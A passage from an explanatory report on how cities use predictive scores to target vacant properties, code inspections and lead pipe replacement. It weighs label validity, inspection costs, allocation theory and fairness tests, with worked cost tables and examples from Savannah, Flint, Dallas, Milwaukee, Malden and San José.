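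Savannah wanted a list of neglected properties because in 2019 it had set aside $10 million to turn 1,000 of them into affordable housing over ten years. The city's past acquisitions were too few and too haphazardly chosen to train a model.

Housing staff had already tried a simple score that averaged each parcel's records for crime, unpaid tax and code violations. They then drove to a few low-income neighbourhoods with many high-scoring parcels and rated properties by eye. They collected 890 usable observations and judged 192 of the properties to be VAD.

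Liang and colleagues started again with the whole city. With the housing officials, they narrowed its residential properties to 5,372 candidate houses and lots with little or no flood risk and a record of tax trouble, code violations, drug crime or fire. City law requires some such record before the government can acquire a property. But the filter meant that the model couldn't flag a rotting house with a clean record.

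The officials labelled 300 of these candidate parcels. Some were chosen at random, some because the model was unsure about them, and some to add variety in location and type. One official labelled 150 and three others labelled 50 each, so half of the training data relied on one person's judgement.

Some of the labels conflicted, so the team fitted decision trees to them and looked for oddities, such as a lone VAD property in a branch of similar properties labelled "not VAD". The officials then discussed these cases and agreed on a label. One official said that comparing the model's output with the staff's choices had exposed assumptions in the city's own process.

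With 300 labels for 300 properties, few if any properties can have independent labels from two officials, so the data don't show how often the officials would have disagreed. Having all four officials label the same 50 properties would have measured this with little extra work. If two officials agree on only 85% of properties, say, a model that matches one of them on 88% has learned that person's habits about as well as anyone could, and calling it 88% accurate at finding VAD properties would be misleading.

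The random forest trained on these labels used seven facts about each property and flagged 1,309 of the 5,372 candidates, nearly a quarter.

### Two labels, two lists

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained a second model without the officials' help. Its labels classed a property as VAD if it had an open violation of certain serious kinds, such as a condemnation or an order to secure an unsafe building. They removed code violations from this model's inputs because it could otherwise have predicted the labels directly from them.

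| | Code-violation labels | Officials' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 536 | 300 |
| Accuracy on its own labels, lots | 91% | 93% |
| Accuracy on its own labels, buildings | 93% | 88% |
| Properties flagged | 377 | 1,309 |
| Survey's 81 VAD lots also flagged | 12 (15%) | 49 (60%) |
| Survey's 111 VAD buildings also flagged | 25 (23%) | 71 (64%) |

The code-violation model predicted recorded violations well, but it missed about four-fifths of the properties that staff had identified by looking at them. A derelict house that nobody has reported has no violation on file, so the training data counted it as sound. A city would not see this problem in the accuracy figures, which give no reason to prefer one model over another and, for buildings, even make the code-violation model look better.

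This is a problem of label validity, which is whether a model predicts what its users care about. Testing on held-back data can't reveal it, just as it couldn't reveal Pittsburgh's inspection errors. In Flint, a crew that dug up a copper line where the model had predicted lead knew the model was wrong, regardless of the records. Here, both the predictions and the labels used to check them came from the city's files.

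The gap in the last two rows nevertheless makes the officials' labels look better than they were. Their model flagged 1,309 properties, about three and a half times the code-violation model's 377, and a longer list will match more of any survey. Random picks of those sizes from the 5,372 candidates would have caught about 24% and 7% of the survey's VAD properties, compared with the 62.5% and 19% that the models caught. If both models scored the same candidates, the officials' model did about 2.6 times as well as chance and the code-violation model about 2.7 times.

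So the human labels mainly produced a longer list. Even so, a city that relied on the code-violation model would have left out most of the properties its own staff had noticed. But to show that the officials' model ranked properties better, the researchers would have needed to compare lists of equal length, such as the 377 highest-scoring properties from each model. The comparison with the survey covers missed properties but not false alarms, so they could also have counted how many properties each model flagged among the 698 that the survey judged not to be VAD.

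### Unpaid tax as a sign of decay

The labels also affected what kind of property each model flagged. Among the lots that the code-violation model flagged, 82% had violations, compared with 29% for the officials' model and 35% in the survey. Almost all the properties that the officials' model flagged had unpaid tax (99.8% of lots and 98.2% of buildings), compared with 75% of lots and 84% of buildings in the survey. About a fifth of the properties that staff had picked out on the street therefore had no unpaid tax, and the officials' model flagged almost none of that kind.

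One reason is that officials weren't judging decay alone. In this project, the VAD label also partly reflected how easily the city could acquire a property, and unpaid tax opens the way to a tax sale. That makes the label reasonable to predict for a department looking for houses to buy. It is less suitable for choosing houses for early repairs, which Liang and colleagues also suggest as a use for the extra properties. Unpaid tax is evidence about the owner's finances, and the house may be sound. An owner who has fallen behind may need a payment plan or a repair grant, and a list drawn up for acquisitions shouldn't be used to decide which.

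The survey was also an imperfect standard, because staff had chosen its neighbourhoods partly for their poverty and judged properties by visible signs such as broken windows and damaged roofs. Liang and colleagues therefore also compared the results with addresses where the postal service had recorded uncollected mail for at least 90 days. The officials' model agreed with those records at a rate of 67% for lots and 35% for buildings, and the survey at 48% and 26%. Postal data is flawed too, because empty lots rarely get mail and a well-kept house can stand empty. None of these sources is a definitive record of which properties are VAD, and they agree with one another only loosely.

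Even the violation records were uneven across the city. The city learns of many violations through calls to 311, its non-emergency line, and neighbourhoods with lower incomes and larger Black populations made fewer calls, so the records can understate neglect there. The team noticed this only after building the model, when it reviewed the data's weaknesses with city staff.

Nobody asked the people who lived in or owned the properties for their views, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model reflects the institution's view instead. This matters more for blight than for pipes, because residents can't tell by intuition whether a buried line is lead, but they may well know that the owner of a shabby house next door is in hospital or that a tidy house has been empty for years.

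Savannah didn't adopt the system for the long term. The city would have needed to combine data from separate departments, pay for computing, train staff and keep checking the results, to find candidates for a small programme. Two of the officials said they felt more confident about using such a model in future, though.

### Cameras and narrower labels

A model can avoid part of the dispute by predicting something narrower that people can check, such as roof damage. StateTech (2023) reported that Baltimore was refining a tool that searches aerial photographs for damaged roofs, to help choose which vacant buildings need emergency demolition. Eight young interns had created the training data in 2018 by marking damaged roofs, and a university fellowship team used it to produce a list of 1,000 properties likely to have severe damage. The tool searched for very dark pixels anywhere on a parcel,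 so it sometimes flagged shadows as holes. The remedy is to search only within the building's outline. Anyone who looks at the roof can tell whether the tool was right, but whether to demolish the building remains a separate decision.

Since 2025, several cities have tried using vehicle-mounted cameras to check for many conditions at once. Cleveland put two on a city car and had surveyed about 158,000 parcels by May 2026, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *New Tools to Improve the Quality of City Spaces*. The city's technology chief estimated that the same work would once have taken 40 officers six months. Staff review the pictures before anyone inspects a property. Rancho Cordova, California, also has cameras on its code-enforcement vehicles, according to CBS News' *Rancho Cordova deploys AI cameras to find code violations across the city* (July 2026).

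A camera solves the problem of stale records because it photographs the property as it is now, whether or not a neighbour has complained. Photographs don't show who owns a building or whether the owner has abandoned it, and someone still has to decide which visible features count as faults. Axios' *AI camera proposal raises native lawn worries* (2025) reported that residents of Huntsville, Alabama, objected to a similar proposal because they feared the software would flag gardens of native plants as overgrown. Even if the software measured the plants' height perfectly, the gardener and the city could still disagree about whether they were weeds.

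Combining the faults into one score adds another judgement. Smart Cities Dive reported that Stockton, California, gives each location a blight score relative to other areas and uses it to decide where to send officers. A relative score works for setting priorities, but an owner can't use it to find out whether a property meets a fixed standard, because some places will always rank worst even if the whole city becomes tidier.

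Dallas has the largest system. City of Dallas' *Dallas City Council Approves the Use of Innovative AI Technology* (2025) emphasised illegal dumping and debris, but also promised inspectors a citywide picture of visible property conditions. After the approval, the city mounted 100 cameras on 50 bulky-waste trucks, which should pass most streets about once a month. Testing began in April 2026, and the software scores each flagged property from 1 to 4, with 4 the most severe. According to TechSpot's *Dallas garbage trucks are using AI cameras to flag code violations*, one owner received a 2 for the paint on a chimney and thought even a 1 would have been harsh. The owner accepted what the camera had detected but disputed how much chimney paint should matter.

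Gizmodo noted that the cameras had flagged more than 21,000 properties by early September, with the most violations in ZIP codes in Dallas's poorer south. The city had sent about 1,800 warning notices. By 18 September, it had issued almost 4,000 notices and 57 citations, according to Brown (2026) in *AI-powered cameras on Dallas trash trucks result in almost 4,000 notices*.

These figures can't show how accurate the system is. Most flagged properties got no notice, perhaps because staff looked at the pictures and decided the software was wrong, the problems were minor, or nobody had time to follow up. There were few citations, perhaps because owners fixed the problems after getting a letter, as the city's chief data officer says about 80% do, or because some notices were too recent to lead to a citation.

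Councilmember Chad West proposed ending funding for the three-year, $2.5 million contract, then set the proposal aside when the city manager agreed to a hearing in December 2026. If staff have recorded why they rejected each flagged image, the council could separate the software's mistakes from violations the city didn't think worth pursuing.

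## When is a better ranking worth more than a cheap inspection or a bigger budget?

A better ranking saves the most money when crews are finding few defects, wasted visits are expensive and no cheap inspection is available. If crews already find lead at four homes in five, a better model can save little. A cheap, reliable inspection can make up for a poor ranking. Where a city must eventually replace every lead pipe, the ranking mainly saves time.

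### The cost of one successful replacement

In Flint, the city later paid contractors $5,000 to replace a line and $3,000 for a dig that uncovered a sound one. Webb and colleagues used these prices to work out how the cost of a replacement depends on the hit rate, r. Crews need 1/r digs on average to find one hazardous line, and all but one of those digs are wasted:

cost per replacement = 5,000 + 3,000 × (1/r − 1)

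| Hit rate | Wasted digs per replacement | Cost per replacement | Replacements for $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | $22,000 | 455 |
| 30% | 2.3 | $12,000 | 833 |
| 50% | 1.0 | $8,000 | 1,250 |
| 80% | 0.25 | $5,750 | 1,739 |
| 90% | 0.11 | $5,333 | 1,875 |

Raising the hit rate from 15% to 30% saves $10,000 per line replaced, which allows as many extra replacements as an 83% bigger budget. Raising it from 80% to 90% saves about $420 per line, equivalent to an 8% bigger budget. Even with a perfect model, each replacement would cost at least $5,000.

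The average also doesn't show how much more it costs to find lead lines near the end of the list. Crews may have found lead at 80% of the homes so far, but if the next homes each have a 30% chance, each line found among them will cost $12,000 on average. A city deciding whether to keep digging should use the cost per line for those next homes.

At these costs, the 64% hit rate at listed homes in 2019 implies about $6,700 per line, while picking homes at random would have hit about 35% and cost about $10,600 per line. AECOM's project manager estimated that developing a model for Flint would cost up to $350,000. At that price, the model would have paid for itself after about 90 replacements. If a simple list sorted by age could have reached 55%, which nobody tested, the model would have needed about 460 replacements to pay for itself.

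### Looking before digging

Abernethy and colleagues used slightly earlier prices: $250 for a check with a vacuum truck, $2,500 for a wasted dig and $5,000 for a replacement. At a home where the chance of a hazardous line is p, digging straight away costs 5,000p + 2,500(1 − p) on average. Checking first costs 250 + 5,000p, because the crew returns only if the check finds a hazardous line. Checking is therefore cheaper when

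250 < 2,500 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is below 90%.

Their paper compares replacing lines with and without checking them first, for 1,000 homes, of which 770 have hazardous lines. Checking every home costs $250,000 and replacing the hazardous lines costs $3.85 million, which comes to $5,325 per hazardous line replaced. Without checks, crews waste $575,000 on the 230 sound lines, which raises the cost to $5,747 per hazardous line replaced.

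That comparison assumes every check works, but in Flint 20% to 25% failed. If crews have to excavate wherever a check fails, checks prevent only 75% to 80% of wasted digs, and the break-even chance falls from 90% to about 87%. Checking all 1,000 homes would then cost between $5,474 and $5,511 per success, which removes 35% to 44% of the saving. Checks can also miss lead, as some did in Flint, and the formula leaves out the harm from lead pipes that stay in the ground as a result.

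The price of a check varies even more between cities. Trenchless Technology's *Inside Cleveland Water's Ambitious Lead Service Line Replacement Program* gives about $2,200 per connection, including repairs to the grass strip and the curb box. If a wasted dig cost $3,000, as in Flint, a $2,200 check would be worthwhile only where the chance of lead was below 27%. (Wasted digs may cost more in Cleveland, which would raise that threshold.)

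The next table applies Flint's later digging prices to both kinds of check.

| Hit rate | Dig straight away | $250 check first | $250 check, a quarter fail | $2,200 check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $22,000 | $6,667 | $10,917 | $19,667 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $5,500 | $6,250 | $9,400 |
| 80% | $5,750 | $5,313 | $5,500 | $7,750 |

With a reliable $250 check before each dig, a city with Flint's low 2018 hit rate would have spent about as much per replacement as a city that dug at the addresses on the model's 2019 list without checking first. A better ranking therefore hardly matters when a check costs $250, but at $2,200 it matters almost as much as it does with no checks.

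Some information costs less than either kind of check. A member of Cleveland's mapping staff went through old pipe-cleaning records and found about 750 connections that the utility had wrongly listed as possible lead. The utility estimates that this saved about $1.5 million. It also knows that about 90% of its old triangular curb-box covers mark a lead connection. At those addresses, even a $250 check would save only about $50 on average, and nothing if a quarter of the checks failed.

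Abernethy and colleagues used a simulation to estimate the combined effect of better ranking and better-chosen checks. Their method cost $5,196 per replacement, 10.7% less than the $5,818 that Flint's programme had actually spent. That would save about $11 million over 18,000 planned replacements. The simulation used homes that had already been checked, and so few of them had sound lines that the largest possible saving was 14%.

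The estimated saving of $11 million is probably too high for Flint because the city replaced only about 11,600 lines. At the same saving per line, the total would be about $7 million. The simulation also left out crews' travel time between homes, which would increase if the list sent them back and forth across the city.

### More digs or a better model?

Suppose a city of 10,000 homes can afford 500 digs and finds lead at 60% of them. If a better model raised the hit rate by one percentage point, the city would find five more lead lines. If the city instead dug at another 100 homes, or 1% of the total, and 55% of those had lead, it would find 55 more.

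Perdomo (2023) turned this comparison into a general theory in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The theory uses the prediction-access ratio, which is the benefit of a small increase in the number of people served divided by the benefit of an equally small improvement in prediction. Serving more people is the better investment when this ratio is greater than the cost of the expansion divided by the cost of the better prediction. If the two cost the same, the ratio only has to be above 1.

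In Perdomo's first model, the benefit of treatment follows a bell curve across the population, and the planner treats the share α with the highest predicted benefits. If the available data explain a share γ² of the variation in benefit, the ratio is roughly γ/α. A programme that reaches 2% of people with a model that explains 25% of the variation has a ratio of 0.5/0.02, or 25. Expansion is the better investment unless a point of capacity costs more than 25 times as much as a point of γ. The proof covers programmes that reach less than 5% of people, and its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four.

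Perdomo's second model is closer to pipe replacement because treatment either helps or it doesn't. In this model, the ratio grows even faster as capacity shrinks, roughly as (1/α)^(1/(1 − γ²)). Perdomo recommends expanding the programme until it can serve about as many people as would benefit, and only then improving the predictions. However, the proof applies only when fewer than 10% of people would benefit and capacity is very small. New York City just meets the first condition, since crews found lead at 9.2% of verified addresses, but Flint doesn't, because its rate was around 40%.

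Comparing gains in percentage points makes extra capacity look less expensive than it is. In the city of 10,000 homes, digging at another 1% of homes means 100 more digs, a 20% increase that would cost $410,000 at Flint's later prices. Finding five lead lines that way costs about $37,000. Raising the hit rate by one point would find five more in the original 500 digs for $10,000, because five wasted $3,000 digs would become $5,000 replacements. That improvement is therefore worth up to $27,000 to the city. With 5,000 planned digs and the same odds, it would be worth about $270,000. A model costs much the same however many digs it guides, so larger programmes have more reason to improve theirs.

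Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied a slightly different goal, finding as many of the people in greatest need as possible, which is the same as maximising recall with a fixed number of visits. They called prediction a "first and last-mile effort", meaning that improvements help most when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation. Between those extremes, a small increase in capacity finds at least as many people as an equal improvement in prediction. They proved this for models that explain 15% to 85% of the variation, when the group in need is 3% to 50% of the population and the programme can screen no more people than that group contains.

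The researchers then tested the theory on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers, using a model that explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of cases became long-term unemployment. An employment office would have had to screen about 40% of jobseekers to reach three-quarters of these cases. A decision tree simple enough to fit on one sheet of paper found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the full model, and an office could close that gap by screening a few more people.

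A water utility that can inspect cheaply could reasonably follow the German example and use a short written rule based on a home's age and neighbourhood. The argument is weaker if every inspection requires a full excavation, because in the theory a false alarm does no harm beyond using up an inspection slot. That assumption is fair for a $250 hole in the grass but less so for a dug-up garden.

The answer also depends on the programme's goal. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) simulated cash payments to poor households in Ethiopia, where surveying a household cost $13 and a payment was $100. Judged by the number of poor households reached, a typical programme already had about the right balance between surveys and payments, but it should have spent more on surveys if helping the very poorest was given more weight. Similarly, a utility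 that wants to protect the most vulnerable households first may need better data than one that measures success only by the number of pipes it removes.

### Ranking streets instead of houses

A list of individual houses is less useful when the price of the work varies by location, as it usually does. Betanzo (2021), in *Deconstructing the Cost of Lead Service Line Replacement*, explains that a neighbourhood programme reduces the cost of moving crews and equipment, and lets the utility combine inspections, repairs to the ground and visits to residents. Cleveland prioritises pairs of facing houses that both have lead service lines, because crews can reach both lines through one hole in the street.

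Milwaukee is replacing its lead service lines neighbourhood by neighbourhood until none remain, with 3,800 replacements under contract for 2026 (Daily Reporter, 2025). *The Lead Service Line Replacement Collaborative* (National League of Cities, 2026) lists block-by-block scheduling among the efficiencies for which the city won recognition.

The size of the saving is much less certain. Betanzo's figures, mostly from 2018 to 2020, compare planned replacements with one-off jobs in three cities. Detroit paid $2,500 for a planned replacement and $5,000 for a one-off, but the planned work was done alongside a new water main, when the street was already open. Denver gave a single figure of $9,000 for both because it had stopped tracking them separately. Cincinnati's planned jobs cost slightly more than its one-offs.

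If working along a whole street is cheaper, the saving can easily outweigh a better hit rate. Suppose it takes 20% off Flint's prices. Crews who pick individual houses with an 80% hit rate spend $5,750 per replacement at full prices. Crews who dig at every house on a street spend less per replacement if at least 58% of the lines there are lead.

A utility can also use a model to choose the streets. Contractors in Flint already worked on groups of homes, and the hit rate in the precincts where they dug in 2018 ranged from 0% to 100%. With differences that large, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right precinct. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) summarises a consistent mathematical result, that choosing individuals beats choosing whole areas only when the areas are fairly similar and the budget is large. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite an eviction-prevention study in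 which choosing individuals worked much better, so the rule isn't universal. In Flint, a ranking of individual houses would have been most useful in places like precinct 48, where about a third of the lines were hazardous.

New York City found that block-by-block work can fail to deliver the expected savings even on well-chosen streets. Its contractors were assigned zones with a lot of suspected lead on each block, and owners were offered free replacements. Only 63% accepted, and many of the suspected lines turned out not to be lead. NYC DEP blames both problems for the lost savings. It estimates that a replacement by its contractors costs $15,000, compared with $10,000 when an owner hires a plumber. A better model would have helped identify which lines were lead, but it would not have raised the acceptance rate.

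### When every lead line has to go

All these calculations assume that the city will stop digging before it reaches every home. But the LCRI gives most utilities until the end of 2037 to replace every lead line. If crews have to dig at every home, a ranking changes the order of the digs but not their total cost.

Another hypothetical city has 10,000 service lines of unknown material, 4,000 of which are lead, and enough crews for 1,000 digs a year. The example uses Flint's later prices and assumes that any checks happen before digging starts.

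| Plan | Total cost | Average wait for a household with lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | $38 million | 5 years |
| Ranking that puts 80% of the lead in the first half | $38 million | 3.5 years |
| Perfect ranking | $38 million | 2 years |
| Random order, twice as many crews | $38 million | 2.5 years |
| $250 check at every home | $22.5 million | 2 years |
| $250 check at every home, a quarter fail | $27 million | 2.2 years |

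The imperfect ranking saves no money on digging, but it spares 4,000 households an average of a year and a half of drinking from a lead pipe. Doubling the crews shortens the wait further, but the city then has to find the $38 million in half the time. Cheap inspections give the lowest cost and the shortest wait, because crews can skip most of the lines that aren't lead. At Cleveland's price of $2,200 per inspection, however, checking every home would bring the total to $42 million, more than the cost of digging everywhere.

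Flint's digs at copper lines are an example. Webb and colleagues attribute a projected $20 million or more in unnecessary digging to the decision to abandon the model, but the settlement later made most of those digs unavoidable.

A utility can still save money with a model if the state lets it declare lines lead-free without a visit. It can also wait for better data before it starts, but households with lead lines keep drinking the water in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) shows mathematically that as a planner gathers more observations, predictions for individuals can improve while the ranking gets worse. That may not apply to pipes, because their material stays the same while the utility waits.

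For many utilities, the main obstacle is how fast they can replace lead lines. Cleveland has an estimated 142,000 lead lines on the city's side and aims to replace about 6,000 a year, so the work would take roughly 25 years. When EPA proposed a ten-year deadline, the city's water commissioner said that meeting it could require two to three times that rate. The utility already has a good idea of where most of its lead is, so it needs additional crews and materials far more than a better list.

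Elsewhere, the main obstacle is getting owners' permission. Travis (2026), in *Automatic Enrollment Supports More Efficient Lead Service Line Replacement*, notes that block-by-block projects often stall while utilities try to reach owners and get access to their property. Newark, New Jersey, required owners to sign up. The city then replaced 24,000 lines in about three years for $195 million, or about $8,000 each, according to the Chicago Fed's *Lead Service Line Replacement* (2022).

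New York City can't currently compel owners to take part in lead line replacement. NYC DEP expects about 2,980 replacements a year under existing law. It estimates that the number would rise to 8,930 if the city council required owners to replace lead lines when they sell, carry out a major renovation or are offered a free replacement. That would cut the time to replace every lead line from as much as 47 years to 16.

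## Which neighbourhoods gain and lose when repairs follow the score?

Poorer neighbourhoods can gain the most when crews follow a score for lead pipes, because in several cities they have the most lead. They can lose out if the score depends on residents' complaints, or if owners have to pay for part of the work. The effect also depends on whether the city responds to a high score by replacing the pipe for free or by fining the owner.

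### When the efficient list helps the poorest areas

Poor districts can benefit even if a city ignores income. If they have more lead pipes, crews who go where they expect to find lead will spend more of their time there.

Klemick, Wolverton and colleagues (2023), in *Customer Participation in Lead Service Line Replacement*, studied about 56,000 properties on the water system that serves Trenton, New Jersey, and several suburbs. Trenton has older housing and more poverty than the suburbs. Among properties where the material of the private side of the service line had been confirmed, the study's figures imply that about 32% had lead in the city and 22% in the suburbs. At Flint's later prices, crews picking homes at random would spend about $11,300 per replacement in the city and $15,400 in the suburbs, so $1 million would replace 89 lines in Trenton or 65 outside it. The true rates of lead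 are probably lower in both places, because the utility had targeted its letters at homes where it suspected lead.

Trenton isn't unusual. Klemick and colleagues cite a federal analysis of four other cities. In all four, lead lines were more likely in poorer areas.

The pattern in New York City is less consistent. *Lead Service Lines Disproportionately Impact Latino Communities*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, summarises a study of the city's pipe records. The study found more potential lead lines in areas with many Hispanic residents and in areas where children were already at high risk from other sources of lead. It used 854,672 residential records, with 16% marked as potential lead and 27% as unknown. After adjusting for building age, population density and children's vulnerability, the study found that a census tract with a Hispanic share 20 percentage points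 higher had a rate of potential lead lines about 15% higher. It found no such link for Black residents citywide, but did find one in Queens. In Manhattan and the Bronx, potential lead lines were more common where more white and Asian residents lived.

Tracts that scored higher on a separate index of housing hardship, based on rent burden, poverty and similar measures, tended to have more unknown lines but not more potential lead lines. Crews in New York who went where lead was recorded would therefore not reliably reach the poorest tracts. The records may also be uneven. The researchers suspected that more of the unknown lines were lead in areas with fewer white residents, which would make the true gap wider. They also expected better record-keeping in whiter areas. If other areas therefore have more unrecorded replacements, the true gap could be narrower.

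### Chance, harm and ability to cope

A risk score estimates only the chance of a defect. A city might also care how much harm the defect would do and whether the household could protect itself until the repair. Three invented homes illustrate how much these three factors can diverge.

| Home | Chance of lead | Harm if the line is lead (0–10) | Share of the harm the household can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
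| A: retired owners with savings | 90% | 2 | 10% |
| B: owners with a formula-fed baby and a water filter | 40% | 10 | 40% |
| C: tenants with a ten-year-old and no filter | 70% | 4 | 90% |

Ranking by the chance of lead gives A, C, B. Ranking by harm gives B, C, A, and ranking by inability to cope gives C, B, A. Even perfectly accurate estimates of the chance of lead would not settle which order is right.

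Multiplying the three estimates the harm that the city would prevent by acting. Home A gets 0.18, B gets 1.6 and C gets 2.5, so the tenants come first. Multiplying also ensures that a home with no chance of lead scores zero. Many cities add weighted points instead, which is easier to explain but can give a high rank to a needy area with little lead.

In its first rounds, Flint favoured vulnerable residents and homes with high lead readings, without using a formula. A high reading is evidence both that a pipe is lead and that it is exposing residents to lead, so choosing by need added few wasted digs. But nobody seems to have measured how many more children this protected than ranking homes only by their chance of having lead pipes would have.

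### Malden: counting children's years of exposure

School enrolment rolls offered a more systematic way to find the children in Malden, Massachusetts, a city of about 66,000 people near Boston. Nearly half of the city's 11,682 service lines were lead, and a state order required it to replace at least 150 a year. The city had pipe records for most addresses but no list of where children lived, so Slavitt (2022), in *Prioritizing municipal lead mitigation projects as a relaxed knapsack optimization*, used the enrolment rolls.

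The school department shared only each pupil's address and grade. Slavitt used mapping software to correct misspelt addresses and match them to the pipe records, then estimated each child's age as their grade plus five. Each child at an address with a lead line adds one "exposure-year" to the street's total for every year left until age 18. A first-grader, aged about six, adds 12, and a tenth-grader adds three.

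The city replaces pipes about a block at a time, so the method adds up the exposure-years on each block and divides by the number of lead lines, which is a rough measure of cost. A block with 25 exposure-years and five lead lines scores 5, so it goes ahead of a block with 60 exposure-years and 20 lead lines, which scores 3. Planners can depart from this order, for instance to avoid digging up a newly resurfaced road.

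The children were very unevenly spread across blocks. When Slavitt ranked blocks by total exposure-years, the first 25 projects accounted for a quarter of the citywide total and the first 100 for 53%. In simulations of 100 projects, even loosely following the ranking prevented more exposure than any simulated method that ignored where children lived, such as choosing the blocks with the most lead lines per metre.

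These results are simulated, and the children-based rankings were bound to do well because they were designed to maximise the same number used to evaluate them. The size of the gap is more informative, since it shows that children and lead lines were spread too unevenly for a count of pipes to substitute for a count of children. No one has shown an effect on children's blood lead levels.

The biggest gap in the data is children too young for school, who aren't on school rolls even though a newborn would add 18 exposure-years, more than any pupil. Most children who are home-schooled or at private schools are also missing. The formula also counts a year of exposure at age 16 the same as a year at age five, although lead does more damage to younger children. Malden still used the ranking to direct more than $2 million of federal money, which seems reasonable because the usual alternative was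 to follow the repaving schedule.

### Milwaukee: putting disadvantage first

Milwaukee gives much more weight to a neighbourhood's general disadvantage. According to Milwaukee Water Works' *Milwaukee Prioritization Program*, the utility scores each census block group (an area of a few hundred to 3,000 people) from 0 to 1,000. The Area Deprivation Index, which combines 17 measures of income, employment, education and housing, makes up 70% of the score. Children's elevated blood lead levels make up 25%, and the density of lead lines makes up only 5%.

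To illustrate those weights, suppose the utility rates each factor from 0 to 100. A very deprived area with ratings of 90 for deprivation, 50 for blood lead and 20 for lead lines would score 630 + 125 + 10, or 765. An area with ratings of 60, 50 and 100 would score 420 + 125 + 50, or 595, and would have to wait even though its rating for lead lines was five times as high.

Milwaukee mostly uses the index to decide which lead pipes to replace first, not to search for them, which would be a strange use for it. The city already has an inventory of its lead lines, which numbered about 65,000, and plans to replace them all by 2037. Prioritising neighbourhoods by need may also differ little in practice from prioritising them by where the lead lines are. In the UW-Madison Center for Health Disparities Research's *Milwaukee Water Works to use UW-Madison’s Area Deprivation Index*, the utility's superintendent,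 Patrick Pauly, says that lead lines are mainly on the near north and near south sides, which are also the neediest areas on the index. The utility divides each year's work 60/40 between the North and South Sides to match where the top-ranked neighbourhoods are.

Milwaukee ranks whole neighbourhoods because clustering the work saves money, as Urban Milwaukee's *City Unveils Latest Lead Lateral Plan* explained, but the ranking then reflects each household's risk less precisely. A family with a baby in a middle-income area can rank below a childless household in a deprived one.

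The blood-lead part of the score misses more children with high levels in areas where fewer are tested. Only about 40% to 50% of Milwaukee's children get tested, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Milwaukee's Data-Driven Strategy to Eliminate Childhood Lead Poisoning*. If two areas each have 40 children with high levels, but doctors test 60% of the children in one and 30% in the other, the records will show about 24 cases and 12. Lead in a child's blood may also come from old paint, which a new water pipe won't remove. There is still a case for counting blood lead from paint, since a child already absorbing it has more reason to avoid lead in water.

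Milwaukee had replaced 12,566 lead lines by January 2026. It doesn't appear to have published a comparison with a ranking based on lead lines alone, or an estimate of the programme's effect on blood lead.

### Two tests of fairness

A city can use either of two tests to check whether its score treats two districts fairly. Equal recall means that a home with a lead line has the same chance of being flagged in either district. Equal hit rates mean that a flagged home is equally likely to have a lead line in either district. These tests can conflict when lead lines are more common in one district.

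In this invented example, each district has 1,000 homes. The city could use either of two cut-offs in the South.

| | North | South, looser cut-off | South, stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes with lead | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| Homes flagged | 440 | 260 | 55 |
| Flagged homes with lead | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Hit rate | 73% | 31% | 73% |

With the looser cut-off, the score flags 80% of the homes with lead pipes in both districts, but most of the flagged homes in the South have no lead pipe. With the stricter cut-off, crews find lead in the same share of the homes they visit in each district, but a household with a lead pipe is half as likely to get a visit in the South as in the North.

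The city could pass both tests only if the score worked much better in the South, finding 80% of the lead there while wrongly flagging about 3% of the sound homes, compared with 20% in the North. Adjusting the cut-off can't remove this requirement, which follows from the hit-rate formula.

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, argue that the right fairness test depends on how the scores are used. If a high score brings help, the worst mistake is to miss someone who needs it, so recall should be equal across groups. False alarms matter more if a high score brings punishment.

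### Housing inspections in San José

Rodolfa and colleagues then tested how much accuracy a city gives up by equalising recall. One of their four cases was San José, California, where inspectors check buildings with three or more homes for faults ranging from pests to fire hazards. The city can't inspect them all every year, so the model ranked 4,593 properties by the chance of a violation. The researchers judged it by the 500 properties it ranked highest.

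About 43% of properties had a violation, and the rate was roughly twice as high among those on the model's list. On past data, the model's hit rate was 30% higher than that of the city's existing risk tiers, and a four-month field trial in 2017 confirmed its accuracy. But the first versions had noticeably higher recall in neighbourhoods with a median income above $55,000, so a dangerous building in a poorer area was less likely to make the list.

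To remedy this, the team used a separate cut-off for each income group. It ranked the properties within each group and calculated recall, the share of that group's violations that each possible cut-off would have captured. It then chose the two cut-offs that gave the groups equal recall and selected 500 properties in total. The team set the cut-offs on one period's data and tested them on a later period's, repeating this over nine periods.

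The adjustment greatly reduced the gap in recall, and the change in the hit rate was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.47). Inspectors in San José could therefore serve poorer areas better without finding noticeably fewer violations. The other three cases, in education and mental health outreach, gave similar results, and the hit rate changed by at most one percentage point in each.

One likely reason is that there were far more properties with violations than visits. If 43% of the 4,593 properties had violations, that would be nearly 2,000 properties, and even a perfect list of 500 could include only about a quarter of them. Properties just below the cut-off were therefore nearly as likely to have violations as those just above it. If the city dropped 50 properties with an 80% chance of a violation and added 50 with a 76% chance, it would expect to find only two fewer violations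 in 500 visits.

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the trade-off could be larger where a programme has enough money to go further down the list, or where predictions are much less accurate for one group. Lead pipe programmes often have enough money to go further. In the table above, moving from the stricter cut-off to the looser one in the South takes 205 more visits and finds only 40 more lead lines. At Flint's later prices, the other 165 digs would waste $495,000, or about $12,400 for each extra lead line.

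In San José, the study also compared recall only between richer and poorer areas, so a list with equal recall for both might still be unequal by race, or for poor tenants of a particular race. The recall figures can count only violations that the city knew about. If inspectors or tenants had overlooked serious faults in one neighbourhood for years, equal measured recall would not show that neighbourhoods were treated equally.

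### When one district reports half as often

Reporting bias can make a score unfair even if it passes a fairness test, because the data used for the test have the same bias. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 buildings, of which 200 are damaged. Residents report 60% of the damage in the first district and 30% in the second.

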